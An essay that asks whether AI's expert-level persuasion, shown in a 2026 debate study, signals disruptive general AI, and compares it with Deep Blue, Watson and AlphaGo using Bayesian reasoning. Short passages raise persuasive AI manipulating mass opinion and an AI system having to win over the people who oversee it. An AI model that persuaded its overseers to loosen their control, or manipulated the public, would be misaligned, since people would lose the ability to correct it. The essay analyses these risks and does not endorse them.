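# Whether AI persuasion is a precursor to broader disruption: the argument from narrow systems to general ones

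## What the argument claims

Since the 1990s, artificial intelligence (AI) has surpassed human experts at one task after another. Each time, some observers have taken the result as an early sign that machines with broad abilities will soon change how people work and govern themselves. Others have answered that skill at one task is poor evidence of skill at others, and that even broad skill may change little outside a test. The newest case is persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, argue by text with survey participants about British policy. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale of agreement.

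Commentators interpreted this result differently. The newsletter *AI Radar #31* presented it alongside expert-level work in coding, mathematics and cybersecurity, and an argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive by 2030. Atlantico's *IA vs humains* (2026), a French commentary, doubted that the result was necessarily a technological break and saw in it a new power of influence. A former competitive debater, in *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, asked whether debating would follow the board game Go, in which programs surpassed human players long ago. These commentators were answering different questions, and much of the dispute comes from treating those questions as one.

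### The terms

A narrow system is one that engineers build or train for a single task, such as playing chess. A general system does many unrelated tasks without anyone rebuilding it for each. The systems used for persuasion in 2026 were general. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed commercial language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, such as ChatGPT and Claude) to win people over by supplying information. The same models write software and translate. Persuasion was a narrow task for them, whereas much of the older argument concerned machines that could do only one task.

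Writers disagree about what counts as persuasion. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users, whether or not anyone intended the change. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses the word only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and counts deception as manipulation. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), a commentary for the research organisation Forethought, uses a much broader definition that includes deception, capturing attention, building relationships and inventing ideologies.

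Whether AI has reached expert level depends on how persuasion is defined. Experimenters usually measure the persuasive effect, which is how many percentage points a conversation shifts average attitudes compared with a control group. By that measure, AI has surpassed the experts whom Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Using the broad definition, Linch places current systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional.

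Disruption means a large change in how institutions, work or politics function, so a high test score does not count as disruption. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) offers a scale with three levels. At the lowest level, a technology permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. At the middle level, it permanently changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. At the highest level, the change is so extreme that it shows in the basic measures of human welfare, as it did with farming and industrialisation. A change counts as permanent if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources at its disposal. AI that permanently altered how elections work would qualify for the lowest level. People who expect general AI to disrupt society mostly have the higher levels in mind.

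A precursor is an earlier event that is evidence that a later one is coming, whether or not it causes it. Some safety researchers use the word more strictly. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reserves it for "but for" skills, which a system must have before it can develop a later, more dangerous ability. Persuasion fits this strict sense badly if the later event is the automation of office work, since a machine could keep accounts without being able to persuade anyone. It fits better if the feared event is an AI system that has to win over the people who oversee it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists it as unclear whether precursors will always precede and predict dangerous abilities.

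### The premises

In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI system matches or beats human experts at one task.
2. Such a success makes it more likely that general ability is near.
3. General ability, when it arrives, disrupts society.

The intended conclusion is that disruption is now more likely to be near than it seemed before the success.

The premises don't quite establish this conclusion, because A can make B more likely, and B can make C more likely, without A making C more likely. For example, if an AI victory over champion debaters frightened legislators into strict controls, general ability might be closer than anyone had thought but disruption further off. The inference holds if the success affects the likelihood of disruption only through general ability, or if its other effects also make disruption more likely.

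Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone anticipate two opposite objections to the third premise. Some people may doubt that even human-level AI could by itself have an effect as large as the industrial revolution's. Others may expect effects that large well before any system is fully general. If the second group is right, disruption could still be close, but general ability would be the wrong thing to watch for.

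### The indicator reading and the causal reading

People who call AI persuasion a precursor may mean that expert-level persuasion is evidence that disruptive general AI is near (the indicator reading), or that persuasive AI would itself disrupt society, before or without general AI (the causal reading). *AI Radar #31* comes close to the indicator reading by listing persuasion with coding and mathematics.

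Burtell and Woodside set out the causal reading three years before the debaters lost. They describe political campaigns that need almost no human staff, and changes of opinion across millions of people in a short time. They warn that, at the extreme, persuasive AI could alter the information environment so much that it contributes to people losing control of their own future. Hackenburg and colleagues also worry about who gains. Influence could pass to those with the easiest access to the best systems or, if everyone has access, to the companies that build the systems and decide which positions they will argue for. They allow that cheap persuasion might instead help small charities and grassroots activists against richer rivals.

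Either reading can be true while the other is false. For example, AI might out-argue champion debaters in paid experiments but never find much of an audience outside them, while the same progress in AI puts clerks and programmers out of work. The indicator reading would then be right and the causal reading wrong, because persuasion would have been a sign of the disruption without causing it.

Nuclear weapons are an example of the reverse. They transformed war and diplomacy but, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe, do not seem to have led, at least directly, to technologies with broader effects. An AI system that could only change votes might likewise permanently disrupt elections while AI with general abilities remained decades away. Atlantico's commentary leans towards this combination, expressing doubt about a technological break and concern about influence.

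Some writers instead use a narrow case as a small model of wider change. One commenter on the essay *how go players disempower themselves to ai* calls Go a "model organism" for disempowerment, in which people hand their judgement over to machines, but grants that Go programs differ from language models. Studying Go players may well show how such a change would unfold, but it isn't evidence about when one is coming.

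### What could connect one feat to general ability

An indicator needs some connection to what it indicates. *Artificial Canaries* proposes finding early warning signs of AI progress by having experts list milestones and map the causal relations between them. For persuasion, three connections are somewhat plausible.

One claim is that persuasion needs general intelligence. Changing a stranger's mind seems to take knowledge of the world, a sense of what the other person believes and the ability to follow a conversation wherever it goes. A machine that does it well might therefore need much of what makes up general intelligence. People who choose warning signs in advance often seem to reason this way. An article summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* proposed fully autonomous driving and conversation systems that could answer complex queries as signs that general AI was approaching.

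This connection would gain support if every system that reached expert level in persuasion also did well at unrelated work, and nobody found a shortcut to that level. A single system that persuaded at expert level but could do nothing else would disprove it. Critics of early AI called the underlying mistake the first-step fallacy, which means treating success at one task as a first step on a continuous path to general intelligence.

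The 2026 result gives mixed evidence on whether the AI's persuasiveness comes from a shortcut. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute its lead largely to volume, since it put far more checkable claims into a conversation than a person could type. The lead vanished against specially coached debaters once the AI had to write at human length and speed. But volume is a weaker explanation for how persuasive the AI was overall, because even under those limits it matched elite debaters who had practised against it.

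The second possibility is that the method transfers, meaning that the technique that mastered one task can master others, even if the task itself has nothing general about it. Engineers would confirm this by applying the technique to unrelated tasks and reaching expert level with little redesign. They would refute it if each new task needed hand-built parts, or if the technique depended on something most tasks lack, such as exact rules and a clear score. For language models, the question is already partly answered, because persuasion is one of the tasks to which a broader method had already transferred. That is good evidence that the method is general, but it also means that the persuasion result adds less new evidence.

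Alternatively, more computing power, more data and better training could improve persuasion along with every other ability. If so, persuasion scores should rise roughly in step with scores on unrelated tests from one generation of models to the next. The connection would fail if persuasion rose only because a developer had post-trained a model for it (trained the finished model further to persuade) and its other scores stayed the same.

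A precursor is useful as a warning only if evaluators can measure it and it appears early enough for someone to act. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that when a third factor causes both the precursor and the danger, the two may appear at the same time. Persuasion could then be a real sign of general ability but give no advance notice of it.

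More direct indicators of rapid AI progress would be better than persuasion, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies the lack of real-time indicators as a gap. It suggests tracking how much AI contributes to AI research, for instance through the share of code changes that AI agents complete. If good data of that kind were collected over time, persuasion would play only a minor part in the forecast.

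### How far one feat should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the inference. The probability of a hypothesis after new evidence depends on its probability beforehand, on the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and on the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. With N for "disruptive general AI is near" and F for the feat:

P(N given F) = P(F given N) × P(N) ÷ [P(F given N) × P(N) + P(F given not N) × P(not N)]

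Suppose, purely for illustration, that the prior probability that disruptive general AI is near is 10%, and that the feat has a 90% chance of appearing if such AI is near. If the feat has a 60% chance of appearing when such AI is still far off, the posterior is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%. If that chance is only 10%, the posterior is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%.

The two calculations concern the same feat but use different estimates of how likely it was in a world where general AI was not approaching. The three connections matter because they affect this likelihood. A shortcut to persuasion, or a training method that improves persuasion alone, raises it and moves the posterior down towards the prior. Two people can therefore accept every figure in an experiment and disagree completely about what it implies for the future. The likelihood is also hard to judge after the event, because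 a feat that has just happened tends to look inevitable, so predictions written down beforehand are more reliable.

With the 60% figure, the absence of the feat would have been stronger evidence than its presence, and would have cut the 10% to under 3%.

A list of feats can also overstate the evidence. If persuasion, coding, mathematics and cybersecurity were independent signs that general AI is near, each as weak as in the 14% calculation, the four together would raise the probability from 10% to 36%. But one advance in language models could produce all four at once whether or not general AI is near. In that extreme case, the four together are no stronger evidence than any one of them, and the posterior stays at about 14%.

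### Capability, use and impact

Capability is what a system can do in tests. Use covers whether people deploy it and its reach, which is the number of people who are exposed to it and pay attention. Impact is what changes as a result, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

Even for capability alone, a test is better at showing that a system has an ability than that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart explain that success shows a system can do at least what was tested, though the result may not carry over to other settings. Failure does not rule out the ability, since further training or better prompting may bring it out.

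An AI system that can persuade people may still have little impact. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is hard to reproduce with people who aren't paid to take part. Identity checks on digital platforms may keep AI persuaders out. The number of people who see a message also usually varies far more than its persuasiveness. Simon goes further and says that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention.

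Linch reasons in the opposite direction, from the modest effects of AI persuasion in the world to a lower estimate of capability. Whether this inference is legitimate again depends on how persuasion is defined. If it includes getting people to listen, a system that nobody listens to is less persuasive for that reason. But the modest effects may only reflect low use if persuasion means changing the minds of people who are already listening.

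The same evidence can therefore matter a great deal to one reading and hardly at all to the other. If AI persuasion reached millions of voters in an election but moved few of them, that would count against the causal reading. It would barely affect the indicator reading, because the same models might be taking over office work at the same time. If AI persuasion instead swung an election through sheer volume of messages, that would confirm the causal reading, but general AI might be no closer than before.

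## Chess as a test of intelligence, 1950 to 1997

The claim that persuasion needs general intelligence has a precedent in chess. For decades, many AI researchers believed that no machine could play chess at the highest level without much of what makes people intelligent. If they had been right, a champion chess program would have been strong evidence of general AI. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without having general intelligence.

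### Why chess seemed to need general intelligence

Chess served as a test of intelligence partly because of its prestige. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes how people had long regarded chess as the height of human intellect, and skill at it as a sign of general intelligence. The game also suited computers. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1950 published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, pointed out that it has exact rules and a clear goal, and is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. He argued that because most people thought chess required thinking, a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their definition of thinking.

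Chess also has too many possible games for any computer ever to work through them all. Ensmenger gives an average of 38 legal moves in a position and 84 moves in a game, counting each side's moves separately, so the number of possible games of that length has more than 130 digits. Yet Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon, three pioneers of AI, estimated in a 1958 paper on their own chess program that a human player considers far fewer than 100 positions before moving. People evidently had some way of seeing which moves deserved attention, and it was natural to suppose that a machine would need it too. Simon claimed that whoever devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

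In a speech in Pittsburgh in November 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, another would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and another would write music that critics admired. He expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs by then. Simon and Newell (1958) published the speech in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) later quoted these four forecasts in full in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Simon also expected that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as people do.

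He based this on more than chess. In the passages of the speech quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he also described a program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O and another that found proofs of theorems, and he listed translation and engineering design as work in the same direction. He expected one method, heuristic search, to succeed in several areas, including chess. Heuristic search uses rules of thumb to pick out a few promising possibilities from a great many.

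The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the strongest version of the claim in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. A program that could beat everyone, he thought, would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

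### How the programs played

A chess program searches a game tree. The root is the current position, each branch is a legal move, and each move leads to a new position with its own branches. The full tree is far too large to search, so the program stops after a set number of half-moves (single moves by one side) and scores the positions it has reached.

The formula for the score is called the evaluation function. A simple one counts 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, adds a bonus for controlling important squares, and subtracts Black's total from White's. A positive score favours White.

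The minimax rule then carries these scores back up the tree. A position takes the lowest score Black can reach when it is Black's turn, since Black wants White to do badly, and the highest score White can reach when it is White's turn. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black's best reply leads to a score of +1. After the second, Black can choose between +6 and −3. Black would choose −3, so the second move is worth −3 and White should play the first.

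Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Once the program finds that the first move is worth +1, it can abandon the second as soon as it finds the reply that scores −3, because Black's other replies can't make that move any better for White. The Chessprogramming wiki page *Herbert Simon* credits the technique to Newell and Simon, and lists three others who invented it independently.

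The saving can be enormous. With 35 legal moves in every position, a search six half-moves deep contains 35⁶ lines of play, or about 1.8 billion. Pruning is most effective if the program always happens to examine the best move first. It then has only two things to establish:

- White's chosen move guarantees a certain score. This takes one good move at each of White's three turns, tested against all 35 replies at each of Black's three turns, which makes 35³ lines, or about 43,000.
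- White can't do better than that score. This takes all 35 moves at each of White's turns, with one good reply by Black to each, which makes another 43,000 or so.

Ideal pruning reduces the work from 35 to the sixth power to something on the order of 35 cubed, so a program can search about twice as deep with the same computation. Real programs get only part of this benefit, because the best move isn't known in advance. They also miss anything just beyond the depth where they stop searching, a problem programmers call the horizon effect.

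Shannon expected a program that searched every line to be slow and weak. He preferred one that followed only the promising lines, as a person does. Newell, Shaw and Herbert Simon took the same approach, but Dreyfus reports that in October 1960 their program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Selective programs sometimes threw away the best move, while programs that searched every line got stronger as computers got faster. According to Ensmenger, programs built around minimax so dominated competitions by the end of the 1960s that researchers had in effect given up on the alternatives.

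### Deep Blue

Deep Blue took this approach much further. In slides for the Hot Chips conference, its designers described 30 linked computers, each with 16 purpose-built chess chips, which together examined 200 million positions a second on average. At that speed, Deep Blue could examine all 1.8 billion lines in the example above in about nine seconds, even without pruning. *Be Afraid* (1997), a column in the Washington Examiner, put Kasparov's rate at three positions a second at most.

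Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue, in February 1996, after losing the opening game. In the May 1997 rematch, Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three.

Herbert Simon's forecast had come true, but after almost 40 years instead of ten. He had already told a reporter that he had not understood that brute force would bring computers level with people (*Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, The Spokesman-Review). Yet in Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an exchange of e-mails, he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. This seems too generous, because a prediction that comes true decades late, and largely through a method the forecaster had not expected, does little to support his reasons for making it.

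### Why the method carried over to so little

Deep Blue could do almost nothing except choose chess moves. Davis, writing after the 1996 match, noted that it could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. He described it as resting on the narrowest possible principles, which is slightly unfair, because its designers tried to build in every evaluation term they could find in chess books. But they converted that knowledge into scores for chess positions, and those scores had no other use. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), who built the machine, also credit its success to a chess search engine on a single chip, parallel computing, deeper searches along selected lines and a database of grandmasters' games. Of these, parallel computing had the most obvious use outside chess.

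Minimax is more general than Deep Blue because it works in principle for any two-player game in which both sides can see the whole position. But in practice it needs exact rules for what each move leads to, a manageable number of moves, and a reliable way to score an unfinished game. A persuader, for example, has no list of legal replies to search and no formula for scoring an unfinished conversation.

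Even the board game Go was out of reach. In *AI as Sport*, John McCarthy (1997), another founder of AI, pointed out that a Go position can have up to 361 legal moves, against about 40 in chess. With 361 choices at each turn, six half-moves would produce about two quadrillion lines. He also complained that chess programmers, in order to win tournaments, had dropped the techniques most likely to be useful elsewhere. Human players select promising moves, divide the board into regions, analyse each more or less separately and then consider how the regions interact. An early Soviet program had rejected moves by analogy with similar moves that had already failed. Without such techniques, programs spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times. McCarthy's test case was a chessboard stretched to 8 by 32 squares, on which people would play almost as well as before but programs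 would be unable to search deeply.

Researchers often called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study to learn about heredity in general. McCarthy compared them to geneticists who bred fruit flies for racing and ended up with some science but mainly very fast flies. Ensmenger agrees that computer chess yielded little fundamental theory.

So the first of the three possible connections, that the task needs general intelligence, did not hold for chess. Hofstadter conceded this after the 1996 match, telling the reporter, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Herbert Simon said he would call what the same machine did thinking, because it combined brute force with some ability to discard useless moves. They had taken opposite sides of Shannon's dilemma. Their disagreement does not affect a forecast, because Deep Blue could not do other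 work whether or not its calculations counted as thought.

The example also shows how much one mistaken assumption can change a forecast. With the same illustrative 10% prior and 90% chance as before, someone who thought a champion chess program had only a 1% chance of appearing while general AI was far off would have had to raise the 10% to about 91% in May 1997. Someone who understood brute-force search, and thought the program equally likely whether general AI was near or far off, would have stayed at 10%.

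### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus had warned against this kind of inference in 1965, when chess programs were still poor. He found the same pattern in game playing, theorem proving and translation: researchers succeeded early on easy cases, announced that much more was coming, and then got stuck. Translation was the clearest case. Dreyfus quotes the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who recalled that researchers had solved many problems in their first year and felt that a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. Bar-Hillel named this mistake the first-step fallacy.

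Dreyfus was criticizing a leading anthology on AI, whose editors defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". He replied that by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. The man has gained height, but he can't reach the moon by climbing taller trees.

But Dreyfus was wrong about chess itself. He argued that good players sense what matters across the whole board before they calculate, and that digital computers could not do this. At most, he expected a formidable partnership in which a human player found the interesting area and a machine worked out the details. Like Hofstadter, he assumed that chess requires the abilities people use to play it. His warning about extrapolation still holds, because it was about what success at one task implies about other tasks, and success at chess implied very little.

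The early replies to Dreyfus were not especially strong. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked the idea that a computer-controlled arm could never move fast enough to play ping-pong. The editors of the anthology had said that nobody had demonstrated an insurmountable hurdle between existing programs and human intelligence. That may well have been true, but even if programs could eventually reach human intelligence, they could still have been very far from it.

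A better reply is that progress can be cumulative without being continuous. Work on one problem may produce tools, faster machines and a record of what doesn't work, which other people may use long after researchers have abandoned the original approach. Making fireworks might help someone eventually build a moon rocket, even though climbing trees would not. AlphaZero, a later program, reused game-tree search in this way, combining it with an evaluation it had learned by playing against itself.

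This reply shows that narrow successes can contribute to general AI, but not that they help predict when it will arrive. If the next advance depends on an idea nobody has had yet, the number of steps already taken is weak evidence of how many are left. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell therefore still had reason to restate the fallacy in 2021, when AI was far more capable.

### What is hard for people and what is hard for machines

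In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec offered an explanation of why chess had misled so many people. He observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at board games, but very difficult to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to become good at perception and movement, so we do these things without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is recent and we find it hard, so we overestimate how complicated it is.

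Dreyfus notes that in 1957 one researcher expected that within about two years a device would read a whole page of print at a glance. Six years later, experts foresaw machines reading only very uniform material, such as typewritten pages, though any schoolchild could read a book.

Moravec's observation implies that a skill's rarity among people is a poor guide to what a machine needs to match it. Champion debaters are rare, which shows that debating is hard for people. But persuasion relies on everyday conversational skills that come easily to most people and were long hard for machines. Moravec's observation is therefore a weaker reason to dismiss persuasion as an indicator than to dismiss chess.

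### After the match

Some commentary at the time was apocalyptic. Time's *Kasparov Deep Blue Funk* called Kasparov's loss of a single game in 1996 "species-defining". According to a Westword column, the chess teacher Bruce Pandolfini said after the 1997 match that man might no longer be the king of his universe and that "this is really the last stand".

He was roughly right about competition between people and machines. Kasparov wrote in 2018 that it had ended for good soon after his defeat, and that a chess app on a phone could now be stronger than Deep Blue. But professional chess survived. When Kasparov wrote this, Magnus Carlsen had just defended the world title against Fabiano Caruana, though Kasparov called the two only the strongest humans. Evidently chess fans still wanted to watch people compete, even though machines were stronger.

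Few, if any, institutions outside chess seem to have changed much because of Deep Blue. On Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, it arguably changed a single domain permanently, since no human could become the world's strongest player again. But chess is a very small domain compared with those they had in mind, such as war.

*Be Afraid* contained the most developed argument from chess to general AI. The columnist argued that Deep Blue had played one game so subtly that experts could have mistaken it for a person, and that computers might eventually pass for people in other areas too. A more general intelligence might take decades more, and self-awareness perhaps a few centuries. The first estimate has held up well, since general systems were in wide use within 30 years. But the inference from chess deserves little credit for that, because the columnist expected future machines to be distant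 descendants of Deep Blue, and the general systems of 2026 grew out of programs that learn from text. The columnist also quoted Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, who said it was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way".

The columnist was also alarmed that Deep Blue's creators could not always tell why it had made a move, and concluded that such machines would grow further beyond human control. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so its engineers were in no danger of losing control of it even when they couldn't explain a move.

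Those who dismissed the match were right about Deep Blue, but some drew conclusions that were just as unsupported. The Westword columnist compared it to a washer-dryer and declared that computers would never be capable of real thought, but the limits of brute-force search were no evidence about what other methods might do. The technology forecaster Paul Saffo was more careful. After the 1996 match, he said that people who feared machines need not lose any sleep "just yet", and suggested that the next arbitrary measure might be a computer that could play Go, or one that could fill in a tax form without triggering an audit.

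## Watson and Go, 2011 to 2018

Go proved a better next test than Saffo could have known. In 2016 a program called AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, and its successors mastered chess, other board games and dozens of video games with less and less help from their designers. IBM had moved from chess to language. In 2011 its Watson system beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM took it into medicine, where it largely failed. Judging by the tasks alone, most people would probably have expected more from Watson, because answering questions in English is much more like paid work than placing stones on a board.

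### How Watson answered questions

A *Jeopardy!* clue describes something, and the contestant has to name it. Watson's software, DeepQA, began by working out what type of answer the clue called for. IBM's engineers liked to illustrate the process with a clue about how, in May 1898, Portugal commemorated the 400th anniversary of an explorer's arrival in India. The answer to that clue had to be an explorer. DeepQA then searched some 200 million pages of stored text and collected candidate answers, often hundreds of them.

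Matching keywords is not enough to choose between candidates. A sentence saying that Gary arrived in India in May after celebrating his anniversary in Portugal shares most of the clue's words. So DeepQA ran many separate scoring programs on every candidate. One checked whether the candidate was an explorer, and others compared dates and places. Vasco da Gama does well on all of these, since he was an explorer who reached India in 1498. A statistical model, which IBM had fitted to thousands of old clues with known answers, combined the scores into a single confidence figure for each candidate. Watson pressed the buzzer only if the top figure was high enough.

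In IBM's first tests, in 2006, an early version of Watson got about 15% of 500 old Jeopardy! clues right, while the best human contestants got up to 95% of the clues they attempted. Five years later, Watson finished the televised match with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. Part of its lead came from the buzzer, which it could press within about eight milliseconds of the signal. It also made some odd mistakes, such as repeating a wrong answer Jennings had just given, because it could not hear him, and answering "Toronto" in a category about US cities.

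### What became of Watson in medicine

Within days of the broadcast, IBM announced that it would adapt Watson for doctors and expected the first products in 18 to 24 months. In 2013 it announced Watson's first commercial application, helping with decisions about lung cancer treatment at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Another large cancer hospital, MD Anderson in Texas, spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it before using it to treat any patients. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described some of Watson's cancer recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. IBM spent about $4 billion on the health business and sold it in 2022 for about $1 billion.

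DeepQA needed a large stock of questions that each had one short, agreed answer, and past *Jeopardy!* games supplied it. Cancer treatment has no comparable data, because patient records are messy, specialists disagree, and nobody can look up what would have happened under a different drug. STAT reported that the doctors who trained the oncology product relied mostly on hypothetical patients.

IBM also put the Watson name on products that had little to do with the quiz machine, so the outcome isn't a clean test of it. But DeepQA was a collection of hand-built parts tuned to one kind of question, and a new field needed new parts and new tuning, as one would expect if the method did not transfer.

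### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They try to surround territory, and they capture enemy stones by surrounding them. Programmers had to handle a huge number of possible moves and also find a way to judge how good a position was. Go stones don't have fixed values as chess pieces do, and according to *Learning to Play*, a textbook on games and machine learning, no scientist had found successful rules of thumb for judging positions.

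AlphaGo instead learned how to evaluate positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind built it from neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers little by little until the outputs fit the examples.

The policy network takes a board position and gives a probability for each legal move. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million positions from games between strong human players on an internet server, and it learned to predict the human's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier programs. DeepMind then had a copy of the network play against older versions of itself and adjusted the copy to favour moves that led to wins. This copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

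The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. At first the team trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. The team solved this by training it on 30 million new positions, each from a different game the program played against itself.

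The tree search combines the two networks. AlphaGo runs thousands of simulations from the current position, and at each step it follows the move with the highest total of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that included the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is how many times the search has tried it. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that u equals P ÷ (1 + N). A move with an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.4 and nine visits scores 0.54. A second move with an average of 0.45, a probability of 0.2 and one visit scores 0.55, so the search tries the second move next. If its average stays at 0.45, its score falls to about 0.52 and the search returns to the first move. The program therefore spends most of its time on moves that look good, without abandoning the others too early.

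When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages two scores, one from the value network and one from playing the game out to the end with a cruder policy that picks a move in two millionths of a second. After all the simulations, the program plays the move it visited most.

AlphaGo searched thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. It used the selective search that Shannon had preferred, with learned networks in place of hand-written rules.

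In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Silver and colleagues say people had thought such a win was at least ten years away. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee had won 18 international titles and had expected to win easily.

### What each successor removed

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. It learned without human games, starting from random moves and playing only against itself. One network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the program no longer used quick play-outs. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

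The training works because search improves on the network's first impressions. For every position in a self-play game, the program records π, the share of the search that went to each move, and z, the final result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). The network had offered its own move probabilities p and its own forecast v. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − π · log p

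The first part is large when the network misjudged who would win, and the second when it gave low probability to moves that the search favored. The full formula has a third part that keeps the network's weights small. The network thus learns to make, without a search, judgments that previously required one, and the next search starts from better estimates.

Two months later, AlphaZero did without most of the Go-specific parts of AlphaGo Zero's design. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so AlphaGo Zero had turned each position into eight training examples. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in one direction. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped this step and used almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In matches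 of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the leading chess program, Stockfish, with 28 wins and 72 draws, the leading shogi program with 90 wins and 8 losses, and AlphaGo Zero's three-day version by 60 to 40. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and the copy that played chess could not play Go. Only the training procedure was general, and each program it produced was as narrow as Deep Blue.

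AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out what position each imagined move would lead to, which moves were legal there, and whether the game was over. MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules in its search with a learned model. One part of the model converts the board or screen into an internal code. A second part predicts how a move will change the code and what reward will follow, and a third predicts good moves and the eventual result. The code doesn't have to describe the board, and training adjusts it only to improve those predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same algorithm also beat the previous best system in 42 of 57 Atari video games.

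Even MuZero was given the legal moves in the actual position, though not in the positions it simulated. For its main Atari results, it also trained on 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second.

### What the Go programs showed about general AI

DeepMind's technique for Go reached expert level at chess, shogi and video games with little redesign, which is the best early evidence that a method can transfer. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a game program could be both general and strong. A forum post titled *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* cites the sequence from AlphaGo to MuZero to dispute Mitchell's restatement of the first-step fallacy. It argues that narrow successes do generalise somewhat, because a solution to one game solves a whole class of similar problems. The reviewer gives the credit to chess,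 which seems wrong, since AlphaZero replaced Deep Blue's methods. The point about classes of problems is still good, but it leaves open how large the class is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long warned of a sudden rise in AI abilities, and Robin Hanson, an economist, had been debating since 2008 whether such a rise was likely. They argued about it again in October 2017, soon after AlphaGo Zero appeared. Hanson expected advanced AI to need many specialised tools and a large stock of accumulated knowledge, which many firms would develop gradually and trade with one another. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky pointed out that the program had become stronger by discarding everything people had learned about Go over centuries. Its design was also simpler than its predecessor's, and a single laboratory had built it. He took this as evidence for his side, and added that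 he would not have predicted AlphaGo himself, because reality had proved more extreme than his position.

Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* that a few simple tools were always going to be enough for some tasks. He argued that the important question was how many tools a system would need to do the full range of human tasks, and that success at one board game was weak evidence about that.

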